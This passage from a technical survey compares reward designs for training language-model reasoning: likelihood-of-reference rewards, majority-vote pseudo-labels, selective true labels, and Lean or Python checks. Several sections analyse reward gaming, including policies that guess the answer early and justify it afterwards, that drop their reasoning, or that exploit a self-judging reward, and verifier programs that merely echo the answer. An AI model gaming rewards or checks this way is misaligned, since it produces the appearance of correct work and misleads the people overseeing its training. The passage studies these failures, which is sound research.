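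They suggest that full-strength training teaches the model to disconnect its answers from its reasoning. Experiments by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* provide some support. On short mathematics answers, their log-probability method, JEPO, worked best when they reduced the weight of its supervised part to between 0 and 0.01. They speculate that a larger weight makes the model memorise reference answers even after poor reasoning. On long proofs, a weight near 1 worked better.

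#### JEPO and NOVER

The average log-probability underestimates the quantity that matters, the log of the model's overall chance of giving the reference answer. JEPO reduces the error by averaging the probabilities over a group of $G$ rollouts before taking the logarithm:

$$r(z_1,\dots,z_G)=\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z_i)$$

A rollout's advantage is this group reward minus the same quantity computed from the other rollouts alone. Suppose the reference answer has probability 0.8 after one rollout and 0.01 after the other. The group reward is $\log 0.405$, or −0.90. Before rescaling, the first rollout gets an advantage of −0.90 − (−4.61) = +3.70, and the second gets −0.90 − (−0.22) = −0.68. With separate log-probability rewards, the advantages would be +4.38 and −4.38. JEPO therefore penalises a failed rollout less than separate rewards would when another rollout in the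 group succeeds.

*NOVER* (2025) turns the likelihood into a perplexity and adjusts it for the length $|z|$ of the reasoning:

$$P(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t\log p_t}{m\,(1+\log|z|)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer. Rollouts with a lower perplexity rank higher in their group. For questions with objective answers, only the best rollout earns the reward, and for open-ended tasks each one earns an amount that depends on its rank. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the probabilities, which takes about 5% of the training time.

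The length adjustment can reverse the ranking. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning give the reference tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.37, and 400 tokens give them 0.30. Dividing by $1+\log|z|$ gives perplexities of about 1.195 and 1.187, so the longer reasoning ranks first although it makes the reference less likely. *NOVER* partly offsets this with a separate reward for rollouts that have both lower perplexity and shorter reasoning than others.

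Across seven sets of tasks, including translation and story writing, *NOVER* raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 31.1% to 47.3%. Supervised training on the same reference answers reached 38.9%.

### Testing the ranking against human labels

A likelihood reward is useful only if it ranks correct responses above incorrect ones for the same question. Yu and colleagues tested whether the mean token probability does this before using it for training. They sampled eight responses to each question in a general set and a mathematical set, and people judged whether each response was correct. They kept 50 questions from each set that had both correct and incorrect responses.

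They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model trained to verify answers scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi report about 0.90 for the mean token probability. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, ranked responses better than the trained verifier did.

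For a reward of 0 or 1, ROC-AUC equals $(1+g)/2$, where $g$ is the gap between the average rewards of correct and incorrect responses. The rule's ROC-AUC of 0.61 therefore implies a gap of only 0.22. The rule mostly erred by rejecting correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. On mathematics, where answers have more standard forms, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the trained verifier.

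The test is direct evidence that the likelihood reward was well aligned with correctness on these questions. But it covers only 100 questions and uses responses from a model that had not trained on this reward. Training could still produce reasoning that raises the probability for reasons other than correctness. Yu and colleagues also checked response length, a common cause of trouble, and found almost no correlation with the reward (−0.06 on average).

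They then trained three models on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, three of them mathematical.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

The Qwen model averaged 52.0% when trained with a separate verifier model and 49.4% when trained with VeriFree. In Zhou and colleagues' own results, by contrast, VeriFree matched or beat a verifier model on Qwen3. Yu and colleagues also found that VeriFree was sensitive to the prompt, with one version of the instructions lowering its score by 8 points. Gupta and Joshi warn that these methods' scores vary between papers partly because the papers use different graders for the final evaluation.

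When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean of the token probabilities with their product and kept the rest of RLPR, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Removing the baseline instead lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. The product was often close to zero because some of their reference answers were longer than VeriFree's seven-token limit.

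### Short answers and long ones

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues made the widest comparison of these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR have short mathematical answers, Alpaca has general requests with mostly long responses, and NuminaProof has theorems whose reference answers are full proofs.

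The table shows accuracy on the two sets with short answers. In each cell, the left figure is for greedy decoding and the right is for ordinary random sampling.

| Model and problems | Untrained | Exact match | Product | Mean | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
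| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards gave similar results, and the small differences are hard to separate from noise with only two random seeds. With sampling, the models trained on log-probability lost between 9 and 14 points.

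This loss comes from the logarithm. Suppose the policy cannot tell two kinds of problem apart, and the reference answer is A for 60% of the problems and B for the rest. The product reward is highest if the policy always answers A. The log-probability reward is highest if the policy gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, because giving the reference answer a probability near zero incurs an enormous penalty. Greedy decoding is correct on 60% of the problems in both cases, but sampling from the second policy is correct on only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A log-probability reward encourages calibrated answers, whereas exact match and the product encourage sharpening. On MATH, the Qwen model's perplexity on the reference answers was 1.55 after log-probability training, compared with 5.85 for the product and 8.25 for exact match.

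#### Proofs

The product failed on long answers. Before training, the Llama model assigned the tokens of a reference proof an average log-probability of −1.29. For a 200-token proof, the product is therefore about $10^{-112}$, and no realistic change in the reasoning visibly changes it. The table shows the results for this model on NuminaProof. Reasoning lengths include about five formatting tokens.

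| Training | Average log-probability per token | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
| Product | −1.286 | 470 |
| Mean | −1.116 | 9 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | 9 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | −1.113 | 5 |

The log-probability reward made the reference proofs more likely, but the policy almost stopped reasoning. The Qwen model's reasoning on proofs shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and on Alpaca both models ended with fewer than 20. Without reasoning between the question and the proof, the gradient reduces to $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)$, which is supervised training on the reference text. The likelihoods match those of the supervised run almost exactly.

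These experiments did not measure whether the generated proofs were valid. A higher likelihood means that the model imitates the reference proofs better, including their phrasing, and a model can learn much of that phrasing without learning to prove anything.

### Why the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the shortening to the untrained models, which gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after their own reasoning. They generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that, within a problem, shorter reasoning tended to give the reference a higher log-probability. Pooling all the proof problems hid this pattern and produced a slightly positive correlation between length and log-probability, but group-relative training responds only to differences within a problem.

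On mathematics with short answers, log-probability training also shortened the reasoning at first, but its length later recovered. On these problems, a model that skips the working has to produce the final number at once. In a proof, the answer itself can contain much of the working, which may be why the model no longer needs to do it separately beforehand. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly suggest that the model can do hidden computation while it writes a long answer. They also suggest that training has more trouble finding the useful steps in long reasoning. They don't consider either explanation complete.

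They tried three ways to keep the reasoning. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both worked, but the reference answers became less likely. The third method first trained the model to write reference answers after its own reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. The reasoning then stabilised at 100 to 200 tokens, but the likelihood of the reference answers only matched that from supervised training.

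Tang and colleagues did better with JEPO on proofs. Their Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave unseen reference proofs a higher likelihood than models given supervised training on the same data. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs lasted about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers, but with much more training. Tang and colleagues scored the proofs only by likelihood, so their improvement has the same limitation.

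### Correct answers in other words

Even on short answers, the reward can underrate good reasoning when there are several ways to write the answer, since the wordings compete for probability. Suppose the reference answer to a medical question is "myocardial infarction", and two pieces of reasoning leave the model with these probabilities:

| Final answer | After reasoning A | After reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
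| "Myocardial infarction" | 20% | 30% |
| "Heart attack" | 70% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 10% | 65% |
| *Chance of a correct answer* | *90%* | *35%* |
| *Product reward* | *0.20* | *0.30* |

Reasoning B receives the higher reward. Training will also teach the model to use the reference's wording, which reduces the problem but makes other correct wordings less likely. Many updates may favour the wrong reasoning before then.

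The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this on mathematics problems, collecting equivalent answers from a trained model and confirming them with a checker. Accuracy improved only slightly, probably because most mathematical answers have one dominant form. Tang and colleagues point out that listing every acceptable answer is difficult or impossible for general text.

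Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to encourage other wordings without listing them. Let $r(a^*)$ and $r(y)$ be the mean token probabilities of the reference answer and of the policy's own answer after the same reasoning. Their reward is

$$0.99\,r(a^*)+0.01\,\Delta\,\mathbf 1\!\left[\Delta\le\frac{r(a^*)}{10}\right],\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(a^*)-r(y),\,0\big)$$

The policy gets a small bonus when its answer is slightly less likely than the reference, on the assumption that two answers with similar probabilities are probably equivalent. But the formula doesn't compare their meanings, so a wrong answer with a similar probability gets the same bonus. It also gives no bonus for "heart attack" after reasoning A, because $\Delta$ is zero whenever the policy's wording is more likely than the reference.

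To test whether DARL kept other wordings likely, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reference answers, and confirmed by hand that a sample of 2,000 rewrites was valid. During training, the DARL policy gave both the originals and the rewrites a higher likelihood than an RLPR policy did. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning tests and RLPR averaged 50.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On seven broader tests, which included code and writing, DARL averaged 46.5% and RLPR 37.0%.

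The bonus probably explains only part of DARL's larger gain over RLPR. On one test each of logic, code and writing, DARL beat the published RLPR scores by an average of about 10 points. In the ablation on the same three tests, adding the bonus raised the average by 3.5 points, from 59.2% to 62.6%, so the run without the bonus was already well ahead of the published RLPR scores.

The writing results also show that training on trusted answers for one kind of task can make a model worse at another. RLPR training lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a writing test from 66.3 to 53.5, while DARL raised it to 71.6. Training with a rule-based checker lowered it to 20.7, so the decline was not specific to likelihood rewards.

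### Answers stated before the working

The reward depends only on how likely the reference answer is after the reasoning. Reasoning that states the right answer in its first sentence and then adds filler could therefore receive as high a reward as a sound derivation.

Whether the reward encourages unsupported guesses depends on its formula. Suppose a policy cannot solve a multiple-choice question and gives each of four options a probability of 25%. If its reasoning favors no option, the reference answer has a probability of 0.25. If its reasoning begins by asserting a random option, the reference answer might have a probability of 0.97 when the guess is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. The average probability is still 0.25, so the product reward neither encourages nor discourages guessing. But the average log-probability falls from −1.39 to −3.46, so a log-probability reward strongly discourages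 it.

GRPO still favours a lucky guess over the other rollouts in its group, though. If one of four rollouts happens to assert the right option, it gets an advantage of +1.73 under the product reward, and each of the others gets −0.58. Repeated passes through the same questions can then teach the policy to state the memorised answer and justify it afterwards, which raises the reward on the training questions but doesn't help with new ones.

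Rewards from an answer key have the same weakness. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out that checking only the final answer does not show whether the reasoning is complete and sound, and that plausible written reasoning can hide a shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, because this never yields less reward than giving up. It leaves a controlled training experiment to later work.

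It is an open question whether reference-likelihood training makes early guesses more common, but the proof experiments show that the reference can become more likely with almost no reasoning to support it. One direct test would be to cut the reasoning off at successive points and measure the reference's probability at each. If the probability jumps after the first sentence and then stays the same, the later steps probably had little influence on the answer. RLPR's baseline wouldn't detect this, because a lucky early guess makes the reference more likely than it would be with no reasoning.

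### Conditions for a close match

The reference answer has to be correct, because a wrong one makes training favour whatever reasoning leads to the error.

The reward also matches correctness more closely when answers are short and have few acceptable wordings. Tang and colleagues studied answers without these properties, using about 22,000 mathematics problems from the Numina collection. At least 40% of the answers could not be verified by a symbolic checker. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the checker raised its accuracy on new problems but did not make the reference answers to those problems more likely. The checker accepts many equivalent expressions, so the model could become more accurate by writing answers that differed from the reference.

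Tang and colleagues also combined the two rewards. If at least one rollout for a problem passed the checker, they trained on the checker's verdicts; otherwise, they used JEPO. Compared with training on the checker alone, the combination improved about as fast on answers the checker could recognise and did slightly better on the others.

Finally, the policy must give the reference answer some probability at the start of training. If two pieces of reasoning give the answer probabilities of one and three in a million, VeriFree's reward differs by only 0.000002 and the policy learns almost nothing. A log-probability reward differs by 1.1, just as it would for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3.

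For short answers, this requirement is much weaker than the one for majority voting. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and one piece of reasoning raises it to 0.004, a likelihood reward can reinforce that reasoning before any rollout has produced the correct answer.

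## Checking a few answers against outside evidence

A reference-likelihood reward needs a trusted answer to every training problem. Several methods use less outside evidence. They obtain true answers to only a fraction of the problems, or they run a proof checker or a program on the model's own answers. This evidence is called an *anchor* because it does not depend on the policy. Self-derived labels supply the rest of the training signal.

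### Removing wrong pseudo-labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong majority answers cause collapse. They trained three Qwen3 base models on the DAPO problems, using the majority answer among eight rollouts as the pseudo-label. Accuracy rose and then fell quickly, as in earlier studies. In a parallel run, they gave zero weight to every problem whose pseudo-label differed from the true answer, and training stayed stable.

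The result agrees with the corrected-reward experiments of Tan and colleagues. It helps diagnose the failure, but the masking is not a practical fix because it required the answer to every problem. Trainers who can get only some of the answers have to choose which ones.

### The corrective advantage gap

Wang and colleagues measure the damage from a pseudo-label by how far it moves the advantages. Let $A$ be the vector of GRPO advantages that the true answer would give to the $G$ rollouts for a problem, and $\tilde A$ the vector that the pseudo-label gives. The *corrective advantage gap* is the distance between them:

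$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

In one example, the correct answer is 6. The eight rollouts answered 3, 4, nothing readable, 4, 10, nothing readable, 6 and 3. The vote tied between 3 and 4, and the program chose 3. This gave the two rollouts with 3 advantages of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Scoring against the correct answer would have given +2.65 to the single rollout with 6 and −0.38 to the rest. The two sets of advantages differ by 2.11 for each rollout with 3, 3.22 for the one with 6, and 0.20 for each of the other five. The squared differences sum to 19.5, and the square root of that is 4.41.

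For a wrong majority, the gap depends only on two counts. If $m$ rollouts give the majority answer and $k$ give the correct one, with at least one correct, the definition works out to

$$s=\sqrt{2G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{m\,k}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right)}$$

Here are some groups of eight:

| Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.33 |
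| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a correct majority, the gap is also zero. Any group of eight with a wrong majority and at least one correct rollout has a gap above 4, so labelling the problems with the largest gaps first prioritizes those where the majority is wrong but the policy sometimes succeeds. This is sensible because a true label can reinforce a correct rollout only if there is one. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the problems where the policy is most thoroughly wrong are labelled last. When all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, they earn equal rewards under either label, so the true answer changes nothing.

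Wang and colleagues also relate the gap to the direction of the update. If the rollouts' gradients are equally long and unrelated to one another, the cosine between the pseudo-label's update and the true one is $1-s^2/(2G)$. In the example this is −0.22, so the pseudo-label's update points slightly away from the true one. For rollouts whose gradients overlap unevenly, they prove only an upper limit on the cosine, and it loosens quickly. When the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix is ten times the smallest, the limit for the same gap is +0.73, which rules out very little. The gap also describes one problem at a time, so it doesn't measure whether errors on different problems would cancel in a large batch.

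### Predicting the gap before buying the label

Computing the gap requires the true answer, which is what the outside check would provide, so the practical method, CARE, predicts the gap with two small neural networks. Their inputs include the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and the distribution of the votes.

The first network estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the most reliable pseudo-labels, usually a quarter of each batch, and multiplies their advantages by that chance. The other problems go to the second network. The size $m$ of the majority is already known, so this network only has to predict $k$, the number of correct rollouts if the majority is wrong. Suppose four of eight rollouts share an answer, and the network predicts a 50% chance of no correct rollouts, a 30% chance of one and a 20% chance of three. The gaps are 2.83,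 4.70 and 5.33, so the expected gap is 3.89. CARE requests labels for the problems with the highest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch, and discards the rest.

According to the symmetry argument, votes and confidences alone cannot separate a right consensus from a wrong one. CARE avoids this limit because its networks also learn from true labels obtained during training, which provide evidence of which patterns go with correctness for this policy. After a warm-up period, however, CARE obtains labels only for problems that the first network has already classified as unreliable, so that network gets little correction where it is wrongly confident.

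The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus true labels for the 20% with the largest gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
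| True labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen questions did not help any of the three models much, probably because it leaves most of the wrong majority answers in training. If 40 of 100 majority answers are wrong, labeling 20 questions at random will correct about eight of them and leave 32. Labeling 20 questions whose majority answers are wrong would leave only 20. Choosing the questions where the votes were most scattered, or where the model's token probabilities were lowest, did about as badly as choosing at random.

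Selecting by the true gap helped the two larger models but not the smallest, whose score stayed slightly below that of plain voting. CARE beat this ideal selection on all three models even though it could only estimate the gap, so its advantage must come from something else, most likely from discarding unreliable pseudo-labels. When Wang and colleagues trained the other selection methods on the true labels alone, each did better than it had with the pseudo-labels included, so a few true labels had not been enough to offset the wrong pseudo-labels. Some pseudo-labels were still worth keeping, since CARE lost accuracy on every model when it also dropped the reliable quarter (or, for the smallest model, the reliable tenth).

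The differences were much larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Qwen3-8B averaged 9.4% after training on votes, 10.5% with labels chosen at random, 82.9% with labels chosen by the true gap, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all the labels. For the smallest model on these puzzles, the researchers set CARE to keep no pseudo-labels, and it still matched full supervision (21.0% against 20.9%) with a fifth of the labels.

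CARE still needs many true labels. A fifth of the 17,398 training problems is about 3,500 labels in each pass, and up to 7,000 over the two passes if it picks different problems each time. On mathematics, the smallest model needed true labels for 40% of each batch to match full supervision.

### A proof checker for the majority answer

For some problems, a program can replace the person who supplies the label. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The policy produces eight rollouts, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

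If no proof turns up, the candidate may be wrong, but the translation or the search may also have failed. Rewarding the majority anyway would defeat the purpose, while giving every rollout 0 would teach the policy nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the rollouts. For each rollout outside the majority, let $z_i$ be the share of the *other* such rollouts that agree with it, and $\bar z$ the average of these shares. The reward is

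$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\,\alpha(1-\alpha) & \text{if rollout } i \text{ gave the majority answer}\\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z)+c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $c=0.01$. The rewards for a group add up to zero.

In the earlier example, four rollouts share a wrong answer, three are correct and one gives another wrong answer. If Lean finds no proof of the majority answer, their rewards are −0.0025, +0.086 and −0.25 respectively, which GRPO normalises to advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. The correct answer is reinforced, which would not happen under a majority vote. But nearly all the penalty falls on the rarest answer and very little on the majority answer. ResZero would have suppressed the rarest answer even if it had been correct.

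The penalty on the majority is also erratic. If the four minority rollouts had all given different answers, every $z_i$ would be zero and the tiny term with $c$ would be the only difference left. Normalisation would then magnify it into advantages of −1 for the majority and +1 for the other rollouts. ResZero is therefore still a rule about votes, and it assumes that the runner-up deserves support when the leading answer has no proof. The only outside evidence it uses is whether that proof exists.

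Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH and averaged nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no Lean | 32.64% | 30.92% | 41.42% |
| Lean; majority vote if no proof | 28.26% | 30.55% | 34.16% |
| Lean; random answer rewarded if no proof | 30.14% | 27.80% | 37.03% |
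| Lean; zero if no proof | 33.48% | 30.63% | 43.23% |
| Lean; ResZero if no proof | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
| True answers | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |

With ResZero, the method comes within 0.2 points of training on true answers for one model and equals or beats it for the others. It also keeps more variety. On the mathematics tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged a pass@k of 59.4% with the method, compared with 55.4% after training on true answers.

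By the published formula, the first two rows of the table should be the same method, since rewarding the majority answer whether or not Lean finds a proof means always rewarding it. Yet the rows differ by 4.4 points on one model and 7.3 on another. Chen and colleagues conclude from the drop that rewarding an unverified majority is harmful, but plain voting also rewards unverified majorities. Either the implementation contains a difference that the formula omits, or two runs with the same reward can end several points apart, perhaps because one has begun to collapse and the other has not. In the second case, ResZero's average lead of 1.3 points over the zero fallback would mean little. Its lead over plain voting is better supported because it appears on all three models, though it is under one point on the Llama model.

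Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a valid proof can still certify a wrong answer if the translation into that statement changed the problem. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the whole pipeline accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of correct answers. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but a smaller share of the answers it accepted were correct (75.9%).

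### Programs that recompute the answer

A less demanding check runs ordinary code. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) presents T³RL, which adds a second language model to TTRL as a verifier. For each rollout, the verifier writes a short Python program that tries to compute the answer from the problem statement. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as verified and gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. The best setting for the paper's main model was $\omega=5$.

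Suppose six rollouts give a wrong answer, one of them verified, and three give the correct answer, two of them verified. If each verified rollout counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes and the correct one gets 1 + 10 = 11, so the pseudo-label changes from wrong to right.

The checks were poor. On rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only 25.0% of the verified answers were correct, and for two other models the figure was 38% to 39%. The checks still helped because answers that passed were more likely to be correct than answers that did not. The published figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B imply that about 13% of all its rollouts were correct, and that the check passed 52% of the correct ones and 23% of the incorrect ones. With $\omega=5$, a correct rollout therefore carries 3.1 votes on average and an incorrect one 1.9. The correct answer can win with about 63% as many rollouts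 as the leading wrong answer, whereas a plain vote would require at least as many.

Counting only verified rollouts was less reliable and could lower accuracy. If the verifier misreads a problem, its programs may reject every correct rollout, and one accidental match then decides the label. With soft weights, ten unverified correct rollouts still outvote one verified wrong one by 10 to 5. The averages above favor counting only verified rollouts, since a correct answer could then win with 46% as many rollouts as a wrong one, but they don't show how the verifier's failures are distributed across problems.

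T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. Switching from TTRL to T³RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a gain of one and a half problems, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. AIME accuracy reached 18.3% when the verifier judged the reasoning without running any code, so about half of the AIME gain came from having a second model look at the reasoning.

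Liao and colleagues also let the policy verify its own answers by writing programs to check them. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TTRL) | 15.8% | 13.3% | 36.4% |
| The policy | 16.7% | 16.9% | 39.8% |
| A separate coding model | 20.8% | 17.1% | 40.0% |

For two of the three models, programs written by the policy itself gave nearly all the benefit. Part of the evidence still comes from outside, because a Python interpreter doesn't make the policy's arithmetic errors. But the interpreter only runs the program it is given, and a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often wrote programs that just printed the rollout's answer, so the check agreed with whatever answer it was meant to test. With that verifier, a small Qwen model averaged 14.3%, compared with 15.7% under TTRL.

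Letting the policy use the interpreter during its rollouts, then voting on the results, also lowered accuracy. Liao and colleagues suggest that errors from faulty code then enter the vote. The method did best where the tool could determine the answer exactly. On two-person knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the verifier translated each solution into logical constraints for a solver, the method raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

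### A model that judges its own sums

He and colleagues present one more experiment as an example of external reward. In the Countdown task, a model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5. The model has to search for an expression, but checking one takes only arithmetic. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such problems. After writing a solution, each model received a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its yes-or-no verdict became the reward.

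Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with a certainty reward based on mean log-probability. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, when the policy seemed to be exploiting its own judgment, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true reward rose throughout. In another comparison, an instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, but its base model learned with only one of them.

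The judge here was the model in training, whose judgment could change with every update, and no program evaluated the expression for the reward. This is therefore not an outside check in the sense used for Lean or Python. He and colleagues argue that external rewards rest on procedures that stay reliable as the policy changes. That is true of a calculator, but the dip at step 200 in their own results shows that it was not quite true of this judge. On this task, the model's verdicts are much better than its first attempts, as in the sudoku experiment of Song and colleagues. The reward is therefore less misaligned than usual, though still self-derived. A few lines of code could have evaluated the expression and provided a real outside check.

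### How often to check

All these methods run their check at every training step. A schedule with fewer checks would use an unreliable reward for most steps and a trusted one occasionally. Whether that works depends on what the model learns from the unreliable reward in between.

If the faulty reward is always high for responses with a certain habit, and those responses are as accurate as the others, the policy soon adopts the habit everywhere. The faulty reward is then the same for every response, so steps that use it teach the policy nothing. Steps that use a trusted reward still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If one step in ten is trusted, learning continues at roughly a tenth of the speed instead of plateauing.

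A habit that always leads to a wrong answer is harder to correct. Let $a$ be the accuracy of responses without the habit, and suppose that the faulty reward also pays for correct answers. On a faulty step, the habit earns 1 and other responses earn $a$ on average, so the habit gains in proportion to $1-a$. On a trusted step, it earns 0 against $a$ and loses in proportion to $a$. If a fraction $f$ of the steps are trusted, the habit shrinks only when

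$$f\,a>(1-f)(1-a),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f>1-a$$

Weaker policies need more checking. A policy that otherwise solves half its problems would need a trusted reward on more than half of steps. If it otherwise solves 90%, more than 10% of steps is enough. These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

In the trigger experiments of Egashira and colleagues, occasional trusted steps likewise only slowed the collapse that a harmful habit caused. The researchers leave repairs that don't depend on full access to a trusted checker for later work. A check can save a correct answer only while it still appears in some rollouts. Once every rollout for a problem is wrong, even a perfect checker gives them all 0 and the update is zero, as in the last row of the table of gaps.

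### When the trusted answer is wrong

Outside labels may also contain errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the supposedly wrong model answers that Shao and colleagues had used as labels in *Spurious Rewards*, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form of the right answer. Part of the surprising gain from "wrong" labels had therefore come from correct ones.

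After cleaning the set, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose labels were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than when it was trained on correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded for format alone. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These labels came from the same model's errors, so the policy already tended to give those answers. It earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the true ones, and its entropy was lower. Although the labels stay fixed and training compares each rollout with them, they reinforce the model's existing errors, as a wrong majority vote does.

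Zhu and Kang then tried five modified training algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels. None consistently outperformed ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. One was designed to correct for noisy rewards, and the researchers gave it the true error rates. Such a correction assumes that errors affect rollouts independently, but a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer on every pass, and the error rates don't show which labels are wrong.

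Labels from people can have the same effect. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of a sample of 600 database questions from BIRD, a standard training set. Five larger models trained on the corrected sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the original.

#### Random errors

How much random reward errors harm training depends on what is randomized. Gupta and Joshi report that when the reward was inverted for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the reward was inverted for 30%. Inverting the reward for a question rewards all of its wrong answers equally. Zhu and Kang object that such random errors are unrealistic, since an answer checker normally gives the same verdict each time.

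Training on random whole numbers as labels did more harm than training on the model's own errors, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is hard to reconcile with the account in Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026). *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* divides wrong labels into active ones, which the policy sometimes produces, and inactive ones, which it never does. An inactive label gives every rollout a reward of 0, so the problem is wasted but does not push the policy toward a wrong answer. Most random numbers should be inactive, but the exceptions may explain the damage. A rollout that matches the random number by chance is usually the only one in its group of 16 to earn a reward, so it gets an advantage of +3.9. Nearly all the updates would then reinforce these chance matches and whatever text came before them. Neither study tested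 this explanation.

Wasted problems also lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, some of which had inactive wrong labels. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 36.1% when half were.

#### Votes that correct the labels

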